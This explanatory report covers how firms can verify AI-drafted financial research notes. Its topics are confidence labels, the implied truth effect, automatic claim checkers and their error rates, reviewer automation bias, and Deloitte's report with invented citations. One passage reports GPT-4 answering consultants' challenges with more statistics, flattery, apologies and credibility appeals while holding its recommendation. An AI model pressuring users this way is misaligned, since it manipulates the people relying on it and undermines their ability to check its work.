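Some products show how confident the model is in its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested the effect of such marks on 5,151 US users of generative AI. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. On a five-point accuracy scale, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so people on average thought even the low-confidence answers more accurate than not. The marks affected ratings of right and wrong answers about equally.

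When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, one participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, and so saw no need to check it again. A firm should display confidence scores separately from verification statuses, because a figure can have a high confidence score without having been independently checked.

More detailed marks can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could open the links in an answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty marks, and the others saw them for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

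With marks on each reasoning step, link clicks fell from 0.557 to 0.318 per question and web searches from 0.342 to 0.247. Marks on each word raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Neither kind made people's final answers more accurate. The groups saw differently designed displays (a bar, a diagram and coloured words), so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

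Bo and colleagues also highlighted uncertain words, but got a different result. On the logic questions, their participants rejected 62% of the bad advice, up from 44% without highlighting. They may also have rejected more of the good advice, though that change was not statistically significant. Participants had already committed to an answer of their own, which may have made them readier to disagree than an analyst who starts from the assistant's draft.

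### What readers conclude from unmarked claims

Warnings about particular items seem to work better than general reminders. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings from several sources on false news and found that all of them significantly changed people's trust in it. However, specific warnings also affect items without one.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 12 true and 12 false news headlines to 5,271 Americans. One group saw no warnings. The other saw six of the false headlines tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. The second group rated the tagged headlines as somewhat less accurate than the first group did, but rated the untagged ones, including the other six false headlines, as somewhat more accurate. They apparently took the absence of a tag as a sign that a headline had passed a check.

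This inference can be perfectly rational. Suppose a reader thinks that a claim is right with probability *p* and that a checker examined it with probability *c*. If the checker flags every error it examines and never flags a correct claim, Bayes' rule gives

P(right | no flag) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

A reader who expects 90% of claims to be right and thinks the checker examined half of them should be about 95% confident in a claim without a flag. If the checker skipped that part of the note, the correct figure is still 90%. A fuller model used by Pennycook and colleagues, which allows for mistakes by the checker, predicts the same effect.

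According to reader notes in 1cademy's *The implied truth effect*, belief in untagged headlines rose almost a third as much as belief in tagged ones fell. If that ratio held for research notes, about three unflagged errors for every flagged one would cancel the benefit of the warnings. The reader notes are a secondary source and a research note is not a news feed, so the calculation only illustrates why a checker that misses many errors could leave readers worse off.

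The same thing could easily happen with an AI draft. If a program underlines three wrong figures in a note, a reader may assume that it confirmed the other forty-seven. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting uncertain passages in AI text, warns of this. The risk is greatest when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because a method that looks for inconsistency then finds nothing to highlight.

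In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. For one group, they marked some true headlines as "TRUE" as well as some false ones as "FALSE". The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because people could now see that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines. Explaining the labelling policy may not be enough, since earlier research cited in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* found that the effect persists even when participants know how the labelling works.

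A firm that marks individual claims should mark those that passed and those nobody checked, as well as those that failed. The grey "skipped" mark in Agentic FinSearch is useful because it identifies unchecked claims, even though it gives no verdict.

### Why a citation is not a verification status

A citation shows where the evidence for a claim should be, while a verification status records that a person or tool has checked that source, and the result. Many assistants add citations automatically, so a draft can have a link after every sentence even though nobody has opened any of the links.

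The cited page can also contain the right number without supporting the claim. Suppose the sentence about second-quarter net sales of $4.82 billion links to a page where "4.82" appears. The figure may cover the first half of the year, be in Canadian dollars, or belong to one division or to a competitor in a comparison table. A reader who searches the page for the number will find it and may stop checking. The full-year figures in the Home Depot memo were an error of this kind.

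A useful status record has to include the company, measure, period and unit that the checker compared, and the location of the number. It should also identify a fixed version of the source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI-written investment reports, gives a separate rate for claims that may be true but that it could not verify because the link was too general, led to changing content or didn't open.

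Citations make checking faster. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some answers had highlights that connected each step to the facts it relied on. The highlights cut the average time per answer from 62 seconds to 47, but also made students more inclined to believe the answers. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, one person said that a link made it seem as if the system had done research, and another admitted to skipping the sources when in a rush. On a busy results day, an analyst could be more likely to accept a well-cited draft without checking it, even though the citations would make it easier to check.

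### Using the status to block publication

One objection to all of these labels is that people stop noticing the word "unverified" if it appears on every AI draft, so it mainly lets the firm say afterwards that it warned them. This objection is largely fair for general disclaimers. With a general disclaimer, readers are expected to check the answer without being given the source, the time or any hint of where to look, and the experiments give little reason to think that it reliably improves decisions. The experiments were too short to show whether people stop noticing the disclaimer, but an analyst who sees the same line forty times a day probably stops reading it.

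The objection that readers may not notice a label is weaker when software can act on the status. A firm can set its publishing system to block a note from reaching clients while any factual claim in it is marked unverified. This also moves the burden from the reader to the person who changes the status, whose name is in the record.

With such a block, an analyst who has to publish before the market opens may mark twenty claims as checked without opening the filing, and the note then goes out with a false assurance instead of none. Requiring the analyst to enter the page and the figure found there for each claim makes this harder, though the analyst can copy both from the assistant's citation. The block also covers only the channels that the firm controls, so it doesn't stop someone from copying an unverified paragraph into an email or a slide.

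Blocking too much would also encourage people to work around the system. A firm could let analysts read and edit unverified drafts, and require a higher verification status only before a note goes to clients or a figure enters a model that others use.

None of the experiments described here tested this kind of block. A firm that introduces one can test it by rechecking a random sample of claims that staff marked as checked. If the error rate in that sample is no lower than in unverified drafts, the block is delaying publication without reducing errors.

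## Checking claims automatically

A firm that requires every claim in a note to be checked before publication needs a fast way to check the routine ones. Most claims in a note on quarterly results are figures, which a program can compare with the filing. The hard part is finding a figure in the filing that measures exactly the same thing as the one in the claim.

### From a sentence to a verdict

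Suppose the retail analyst's assistant writes, "Second-quarter net sales rose 4.3% to $4.82 billion, helped by demand for garden products."

The program first splits the sentence into claims, which here are the level of net sales, the growth rate and the reason for the growth. Each claim must include the company and the quarter, because nobody can check "rose 4.3%" without them. The program also assigns each claim a type, which determines how to check it. When Luo and colleagues had people review 500 of their program's claim records, the splits were right in 96% of cases and the types in 91%.

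Next, the program searches the tables and text of the source documents for evidence on each claim. In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a model to link claims to evidence. It scored 87.2% on F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found. They estimate that about 13% of links are wrong, and those mistakes carry over into later steps.

The third step is to check that the evidence and the claim concern the same company, period, unit and accounting basis. The retailer's 10-Q gives net sales for the quarter and for the first half, often in adjacent columns, and the earnings release may add an adjusted figure. Only one of these figures can confirm or contradict the claim.

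The program then recomputes every calculated figure in the draft. If the filing gives net sales of $4,817 million this year and $4,618 million last year, growth is (4,817 − 4,618) ÷ 4,618 ≈ 4.3%. The comparison needs a rule for rounding. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) allows half a unit of the last digit in the claim, so "$4.82 billion" matches anything from $4,815 million to $4,825 million. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) allows half a unit of the last digit in the filing, which is $0.5 million here. Applied literally, that rule would reject "$4.82 billion" because it differs from the filed figure by $3 million.

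Finally, the program accepts or rejects the claim, or abstains if the evidence does not settle it. Here it can accept the level and the growth rate, but the best evidence it can find for the reason is a sentence in which management mentions garden products.

### What went wrong in 190 agent runs

Guan and colleagues designed their checker, FinVerify, around mistakes that agents had made. They started from 357 recorded runs in a public dataset by Snorkel AI, in which agents based on five models answered questions about company finances. The dataset marks 190 of the answers as wrong, and the researchers sorted these by earliest cause.

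| Category | What went wrong | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | The evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the claim | 145 | 76.3% |
| Financial-model fidelity | The agent used the wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Comparability | The numbers differed in company, unit, measure or accounting basis | 8 | 4.2% |
| Temporal integrity | The period was wrong, out of date or not yet available | 3 | 1.6% |
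| Accounting integrity | The agent made an error in arithmetic or sign, or broke an accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% |

A language model sorted each run in a single call, and no person checked the results, so the order of the three small categories is uncertain. Source errors would still be the largest category even if the model had misclassified a third of them.

Only two of the 190 errors were in the arithmetic, so repeating an agent's calculations would catch very few of its errors. In one run, the agent computed −27 + 21 = −6 and then reported an increase of $6 million. Wrong growth calculations made up about 15% of the refuted claims in the memo study, but the two counts are hard to compare because a growth rate correctly computed from the wrong table is classed under source fidelity in the count of 190.

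One run about Walmart shows how a source error can reverse a conclusion. Asked how the retailer's US and international operations had performed, the agent used a table of total income before tax, although the question called for income from continuing operations. It answered that non-US income had fallen 8.9%, but the correct figure was a rise of 65.6%. Neither searching the filing for the agent's numbers nor repeating the calculation would reveal the mistake, because the numbers come from a real table. FinVerify's source check should reject the claim, because it compares a reported value with the figure the company filed for the measure in question.

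In another run, the agent was asked how significant Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment is. It divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. Guan and colleagues say it should have divided by the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both denominators. The combined segment revenue must be about 9% larger than the company total, presumably because it includes sales between segments. FinVerify's comparability check tests whether the numbers in a calculation have the same scope and accounting basis. It should reject the 19.1%, because a segment figure that includes internal sales does not match a company total that excludes them.

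Guan and colleagues don't report FinVerify's verdict on either run. They also don't say which check applies to each example, but the examples are in the same order as the categories.

The Caterpillar case also depends on a convention. An analyst could reasonably publish 19.1% as the segment's share of company revenue if the note said so. Such choices are common. Zhu and colleagues count 194 of the 216 rules behind NumTrace's reference answers as their own design choices. A firm that installs a checker should find out which conventions it enforces, or analysts will have defensible figures rejected.

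### What the model does and what the rules do

FinVerify uses a language model to read the material and fixed rules to make the decision. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives the question, the evidence and the record of the agent's work, and fills in a structured form with the requested measure, the agent's calculation and any cut-off date. For each number in the calculation, it copies a supporting quote from the evidence and adds the period, unit, scale, company and accounting basis.

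Code then searches the evidence for each quote and discards any quote that is missing or doesn't contain the number. A number without a valid quote cannot pass the source check, so FinVerify abstains. An invented quote can therefore reduce the number of verdicts but cannot get a claim accepted. If the model copies a real quote but attaches the wrong year to it, the code won't detect the error. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

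The rules then determine which of the five checks apply, and the model cannot skip any that do. The source check applies to every number, while the date check applies only if there is a cut-off date. FinVerify accepts a claim only if every applicable check passes. It rejects a claim if any check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains.

For the complicated answers in the agent runs, the model uses several calls to list the facts the question requires, extract the agent's claims and match them to tables in the 10-K. The rules still determine the verdict, but it depends more on the model's interpretation.

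A question about Texas Instruments shows why the checker also needs a formula from an independent source. The question asked for total current assets in fiscal 2025, and the answer was $8,946 million. FinVerify's model reconstructed the calculation from the filing as

3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946.

All four numbers were in the filing, for the right year and in the right unit, and they were added correctly, so the source, date, comparability and recalculation checks all passed. But Texas Instruments' XBRL filing includes a *calculation linkbase*, a file that lists which items add up to each subtotal. It lists five items for current assets, including inventory of $4,804 million, and they add up to $13,750 million. FinVerify rejected the answer because it differed from this total by more than the 0.01% allowed, or about $1.4 million.

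### Results against a language model as judge

The usual alternative is an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the question, the evidence and the answer and decides whether the answer is right. A judge needs no formulas or tagged data and can assess prose as well as numbers, but it doesn't record which checks it made.

Two measures are needed to compare checkers:

precision = right answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

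coverage = answers accepted or rejected ÷ all answers.

A checker can raise its precision by abstaining on every hard case, but this lowers its coverage. Guan and colleagues applied FinVerify and a judge to the 357 agent runs, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both.

| | FinVerify | LLM judge | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 69 | 155 | 167 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 21 | 120 | 190 |
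| Wrong answers rejected | 135 | 69 | 0 |
| Right answers rejected | 65 | 12 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 67 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 76.7% | 56.4% | 46.8% |
| Coverage | 81.2% | 99.7% | 100% |

FinVerify accepted far fewer wrong answers than the judge did, but 21 of the 90 answers it accepted, nearly a quarter, were still wrong.

The 81.2% coverage is also easy to misread because it includes rejections. FinVerify accepted only 90 of the 357 answers, or 25%. A person would have to look at the other 267, compared with 82 after the judge. About a third of FinVerify's rejections were mistakes, and it accepted only 69 of the 167 right answers.

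The comparison favours FinVerify in two ways. Its designers derived the error categories from the same runs they tested it on. It could also read the 10-K tables, while the judge had only the agent's record. Part of the gap between 76.7% and 56.4% may therefore come from better evidence rather than the fixed rules. A judge based on a stronger model might also do better.

The researchers repeated the comparison on four sets of questions that mostly had a single number as the answer.

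| Test | What FinVerify could check against | FinVerify's precision | Judge's precision | Precision with no checker | Wrong answers FinVerify accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | The agent's record and 10-K tables | 76.7% | 56.4% | 46.8% | 21 of 190 |
| XBRLFiling | Filed XBRL facts and the companies' own formulas | 99.8% | 98.4% | 83.9% | 1 of 96 |
| FinanceBench | Passages from filings, and XBRL facts where available | 87.9% | 69.7% | 67.2% | 4 of 22 |
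| FinQA | A passage and a table | 89.0% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 49 of 93 |
| TAT-QA | A passage and a table | 92.1% | 93.1% | 90.9% | 43 of 54 |

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where companies had filed both the figures and the formulas in machine-readable form. The judge's precision was almost as high, but the judge rejected 247 of the 501 right answers, while FinVerify rejected 17. The judge again saw only an excerpt of the filing. XBRLFiling is a narrow test, because its questions cover only subtotals such as total current assets, and the filings state how to calculate nearly all of them.

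On FinQA and TAT-QA, FinVerify had only a passage and a table to work from, and it accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Its precision there looks high mainly because most of the answers were already correct. When a vendor quotes a precision figure, a firm should ask what share of the answers were correct before checking.

Research notes contain a much smaller share of wrong claims than any of these tests. Among the claims that the program in the memo study could settle, about 3% were wrong. At that rate, a note with fifty claims would contain 1.5 wrong ones on average. If FinVerify performed as it did on the agent runs, it would reject about one wrong claim and 19 correct ones. If it performed as it did on XBRLFiling, it would reject nearly all the wrong claims and fewer than two correct ones.

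These estimates are rough because each agent run was a long answer with several parts, while a note's claims are shorter. Still, an analyst who checks twenty rejected claims and finds one real error may soon stop checking them. Automatic rejection is therefore practical for figures with a matching XBRL fact. For other claims, a firm might use the verdict only to decide which ones a person checks first.

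### How VeriFin, FinGround and NumTrace differ

VeriFin checks a single numerical answer against XBRL data, and FinVerify's source and accounting checks follow the same approach. A language model proposes what the question requires. Code then identifies the accounting concept, period and unit, and takes the value from the filed fact, even if the model read a different figure. The formula must come from the question, the company's calculation linkbase, a registry of standard definitions or the text of the filing, never from the answer being tested. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of equations can all be true at once, compares the result with the answer.

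Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations, but it also failed to accept some correct answers. When it checked GPT-5.5's answers to the 403 questions in TAT-DQA, it accepted 282 correct answers, rejected 28 and left 80 answers undecided. In one false rejection, VeriFin compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for fiscal 2026. It also abstained in several cases where the figures were in the source, because it could not link them to the right accounting concept.

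VeriFin's perfect record is less certain because in two of the 18 combinations it accepted only ten answers, which is compatible with a true precision as low as 69%. The researchers also built XBRLFiling from the kind of calculation relationships that VeriFin reads, and 19 of the 59 measures in VeriFin's registry are specific to FinanceBench. When Guan and colleagues ran FinVerify on the same answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, it accepted one wrong answer on XBRLFiling and four on FinanceBench. They attribute those four partly to the benchmark, because each accepted value appears in the benchmark's written reference answer or follows from it.

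FinGround checks prose by splitting an answer into six types of claim: numbers, dates, facts about companies and people, comparisons, references to regulations, and calculated figures. For calculated figures, it chooses from 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from tables and allows a difference of 0.5%. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it found 90.2% of the false claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were false.

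FinGround is weaker at catching small numerical errors. On 50 claims whose figures were within 5% of the correct value, it found only 71.4% of the errors. Such errors are common when an assistant confuses an original figure with a restated one, and they are the hardest for a reader to notice. The researchers recommend that people check every number where a small error would matter.

The evaluation also relied heavily on OpenAI's models. GPT-4o labelled the training examples, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 wrote the test answers. The labels seem sound, since the detector's F1 was almost the same against experts' labels (90.8%) as in the main test (91.4%). Its F1 fell to about 88% on answers from Llama and Claude models.

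In a four-week trial at one firm, 24 analysts put 1,847 queries to FinGround and reported 27 errors that the tool had missed. The trial had no comparison group, and the count includes only errors that the analysts noticed. FinGround can also rewrite claims it has flagged, but in a separate test, 4.1% of the rewritten claims contained a new error, so a firm should treat a rewritten claim as unverified.

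NumTrace tests agents against reference answers prepared in advance, so it cannot check live drafts. It separates three questions that most checkers merge into one verdict: whether the digits and arithmetic match the source (*value*), whether the number belongs to the company, measure, period, unit and scope in the claim (*binding*), and whether the cited document is authoritative and backs both the value and the binding (*support*).

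Two answers pass the value check but fail on binding. Asked how many shares of the video game company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a Form 13F, the quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings, but it covers only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Another answer gave ExxonMobil's debt due within one year as $4.89 billion, which is only the long-term debt falling due. The correct figure is $4.955 billion, which includes $63 million of bank loans.

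Zhu and colleagues call this a "right number, wrong account" error. It occurred in 67.5% to 81.8% of the claims that failed any check, depending on the model. The rates are more reassuring for analysts who write about company results. On questions about financial statements, the error affected 1.8% of scored claims from Claude Opus 5.5, 0.7% from GPT-6 Astra and 5.4% from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The high rates came from questions about Form 13F, especially those about groups of managers, where fewer than half of the claims passed the binding check.

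NumTrace also shows how much a faulty checker can distort results. When the researchers first examined a sample of 224 failures by Claude, they found that faults in their own scoring program had caused 172 of them. Fixing the program raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to the answers. A financial analyst then checked 360 claims against the filings, and the results suggest that about 5% of the claims that pass on binding are wrong and about 20% of those that fail are right. A firm should have people review a sample of a checker's verdicts, including acceptances, before letting the checker change a claim's verification status.

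### Mistakes that the writer and the checker share

Checking an answer with a second calculation helps little if both rest on the same misreading. In the Texas Instruments case, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the answer and reconstructed the calculation, and it left out inventory both times. Only a comparison with the company's own formula revealed the error.

The judge that Hall and colleagues tested may show the same problem on a larger scale. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered the 600 XBRLFiling questions, the judge accepted 456 of its wrong answers, compared with only one from GPT-5.5. The paper doesn't name the model behind the judge, but such a large difference suggests that each model judged its own answers. If so, a model that couldn't answer a question usually couldn't tell that its answer was wrong either.

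Stronger judges come closer to VeriFin's performance but don't match it. For GPT-5.5's answers on XBRLFiling, VeriFin and the judge performed almost equally well. On TAT-DQA, the judge accepted 31 wrong answers, while VeriFin accepted none. The reported percentages imply that this judge accepted nearly all of the 403 answers.

Using a different model as the judge should help, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, such as defining free cash flow incorrectly. Independent evidence is a stronger safeguard, and the FinVeriQA prototype lacked it when it accepted AMD's figures as NVIDIA's. A checker that confirms the company's name in the original filing does not depend on what the writing model retrieved.

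The writer and the checker may both rely on a source that is out of date or wrong. Guo and colleagues warn that "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the source. If the source bundle contains the original 10-Q but not the amended one, the writer will use the old figure and the checker will mark it as supported.

### Claims with nothing to match

Checking each claim separately cannot reveal what a note leaves out. A note on a retailer may contain fifty correct figures and still omit a fall in comparable sales. In the agent runs, FinVerify's model listed the facts that each question required, and any missing fact counted as a rule violation. This works for a precise question, but "write a note on the quarter" doesn't specify which facts are essential. A firm could supply its own list for each industry, with comparable sales, margins and inventory for retailers, and have the program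 look for each item.

A program can only partly check causal explanations. If the 10-Q quotes management as crediting garden products for higher sales, a program can confirm the quotation but not that garden products were the cause, and management may prefer that explanation to a less flattering one. Wording the claim as "management attributed the increase to garden products" lets a program verify it and tells the reader whose explanation it is.

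Judgements often mix a fact with an opinion. In one run that Guan and colleagues describe, an agent found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations are due after more than five years. It called this the majority and concluded that the schedule reduces near-term pressure on the company's cash. A program can reject "majority", because 43.3% is less than half, but it can't look up how much near-term pressure is too much, because the filing has no such entry. The program in the memo study set aside about one claim in eight as opinion or disclaimer, so a note can pass every automatic check even if no one has examined its main conclusion.

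A checker also can't verify that a forecast will prove correct. If management expects sales to grow by 2% to 4%, a checker can confirm that range and that the note's assumption of 3% falls within it, but the first filing that could contradict the 3% is next year's 10-K.

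## Review by people

People must judge the claims that no program can settle, and they differ in how carefully they check. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied accountants whose software suggests a category for each company transaction, with a confidence score. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants.

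*AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept a suggestion even if it had been flagged as uncertain. According to a blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, the harder task of assigning income and costs to the right period.

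Firms whose accountants used the AI kept more detailed books and closed them 7.5 days sooner each month. Neither measure counts errors, and the firms had chosen whether to use the software. A small pilot experiment avoided this selection problem by assigning the AI at random, and accountants who had it categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those who didn't. An accountant with AI can therefore do better than an accountant alone, but a firm can't learn from this how many of the AI's mistakes the accountant caught.

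### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can judge *materiality*, meaning whether an error is important enough to change a reader's decision, while most automatic checkers treat every mismatch alike. In a note on a large retailer, a wrong count of new stores may be harmless, but a wrong profit margin may reverse the recommendation. For a young chain whose value depends on opening stores, the count may matter more than the margin.

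A reviewer who knows the company can also notice what a note leaves out. An analyst who has followed retailers for years, for example, expects to see comparable sales. Omissions seem hard for automatic reviewers to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. The test compared only AI systems, so it doesn't show that people would have spotted the gaps.

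Third, reviewers judge whether the argument follows. Suppose a draft reports that net sales rose 4.3% and concludes that the retailer is winning customers. The figure may be correct, but if the retailer raised its prices by 5%, it probably sold slightly fewer goods than a year earlier. No line in the 10-Q contradicts the conclusion, so a program that checks claims against the filing will not flag it.

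### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, describes two ways it causes mistakes. A person may follow wrong advice, for example by approving a growth rate that the assistant took from the wrong column. A person may also miss a problem, such as a fall in comparable sales, because the assistant's draft didn't mention it.

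MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions, even though 62% of those surveyed said they worried about errors in AI-generated reporting. Worrying about errors in general evidently doesn't make people reject a particular suggestion.

Even experts who are asked to look for errors miss many of them. *EduPanel* (2026), which describes an AI system that rates teaching videos, tested this by planting wrong ratings among the system's correct ones and asking experts how far they agreed with each. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of the largest, which were four points off. Rating a video is more subjective than checking a revenue figure, so an analyst with the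 filing open should do better, but an analyst judging whether a forecast is reasonable may not.

Many people check AI output only sometimes or not at all. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered the question on checking said they did so at least some of the time. But TechRadar's *Crunch time* cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which two-thirds of workers did not evaluate AI output for accuracy. Both results can be true if many people check occasionally and skip it when busy. Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey in which knowledge workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically at work.

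For analysts, the amount of material seems to matter more than the rush to publish. In December 2023 the data provider FactSet added an AI assistant, Mercury, to its platform at no extra charge. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) compared US analysts' reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch. They used 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024. Relative to the other reports, those citing FactSet after the launch used 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and applied 21% more analytical methods. They were also more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement.

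The earnings forecasts in these reports became less accurate. Xue and colleagues measured each forecast against those of other analysts covering the same company over the previous 90 days:

accuracy = (median error of all analysts − the analyst's own error) ÷ standard deviation of all analysts' errors.

If the median analyst misses earnings by 10 cents a share and the standard deviation is 4 cents, an analyst who misses by 12 cents scores −0.5.

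The decline in accuracy was concentrated among analysts who covered more complex portfolios, worked in smaller teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same information showed no decline, which suggests that the analysts had more material than they could process, rather than worse material. The fastest reports didn't explain the decline either.

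Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet but not whether the analyst had used Mercury, which is an important gap in the study. They also cite other studies in which access to AI improved forecasts. Their results are still a reason for a firm to count review time when deciding how many companies an analyst with an assistant can cover.

Fluent prose can also weaken a reviewer's doubts, especially if the reviewer raises them with the model that wrote the draft. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and their co-authors studied 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that when consultants questioned the model's answers, it first produced more statistics to support its recommendation. If a consultant persisted,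 it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it combined claims about its credibility, logical arguments and appeals to rapport.

Walsh doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong answer as a result. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, and the 72 may be those who tried to validate the model's output. Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation isn't necessarily an error.

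Newer models may back down more easily when challenged, but that wouldn't make checking in the chat more reliable, because a model that withdraws a correct figure also misleads the reviewer. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat. For a research note, that means opening the filing, where the figure doesn't depend on how the reviewer phrases the question.

Firms also have to consider how future reviewers will learn the work. An analyst who has calculated hundreds of margins can often see that one looks wrong. If assistants take over those calculations, new analysts may not develop that sense. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. The gap between senior and junior accountants in Choi and Xie's study is consistent with this concern, but junior staff also knew less before AI arrived.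 Measuring the effect of lost practice would require following the same analysts for years, and none of these studies did.

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and reject good output. Gies Business (2026) describes research in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted high-quality AI-based advice. Senior auditors are susceptible too. In experiments described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), highly experienced auditors largely ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. A firm that only warns its reviewers about AI errors may therefore lead them to reject more output without improving their judgment about what to reject.

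### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm gave the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) a report that contained invented references. The department had commissioned the report to find out whether the system behind its welfare compliance rules worked as intended. The report cost about US$290,000, according to Paoli (2025).

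An outside academic who studies welfare found the errors and prompted a journalist's enquiry of 22 August, the first letter in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*. Deloitte's report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and Crawford confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. A fourth work, by Terry Carney, was real but was cited under the wrong title. According to the enquiry, Deloitte cited it to support a point about system design, but the article criticised excessive conditions on welfare.

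The invented references would have looked plausible to someone who only read the footnotes, because Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law. Searching a library catalogue for the two books would have taken a few minutes. The Carney article shows why a reviewer has to open a source as well as confirm that it exists.

According to the letters, DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Firms often treat such tasks as clerical and leave them until the end, so an AI tool may complete the footnotes after a reviewer has approved the argument, without anyone checking them.

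DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte carried out a separate review under its chief risk officer, corrected the references and the summary of the court case, and said the findings and recommendations were unaffected. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

The special review may have missed something too. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the September version as containing a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. In February 2026, DEWR replaced that version with another corrected one.

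### How much a spot check finds

If a memo contains 50 claims and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each against its source, a full check takes 100 minutes. An analyst with five companies reporting on the same day would need more than eight hours to check all five memos, so many reviewers will check only a sample.

If one claim is wrong and the reviewer checks ten at random, the chance of missing it is 40/50, or 80%. If three are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

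40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 ≈ 50%.

The first fraction is the chance that the first wrong claim falls outside the sample, and the other two are the chances that the second and third do as well.

| Claims checked at random | Time | Chance of finding the only wrong claim | Chance of finding at least one of three | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 20% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 25 | 50 minutes | 50% | 88% | 12% |
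| 40 | 80 minutes | 80% | 99% | 50% |
| 50 | 100 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A spot check that finds no errors is weak evidence that a memo is correct. In the study by Luo and colleagues, about 40% of memos contained a refuted claim. If each of those memos contained exactly one, finding nothing wrong in ten claims lowers the chance that a memo contains an error only from 40% to about 35%.

These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every wrong claim they check. If reviewers caught only 44%, like the experts rating teaching videos, and a report contained one error, they would find it about 9% of the time with ten random checks and 44% of the time by checking every claim. Spending the full two minutes with the source open may matter as much as checking more claims.

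A reviewer can also check only the claims that a conclusion depends on. Suppose the memo concludes that the retailer's profits will keep growing because sales and margins are rising while inventory stays under control. That conclusion might depend on eight figures: net sales, gross margin and inventory for this year and last year, comparable sales growth, and management's forecast. Checking them takes 16 minutes. If one is wrong, the reviewer finds it, whereas ten random checks would find it only 20% of the time.

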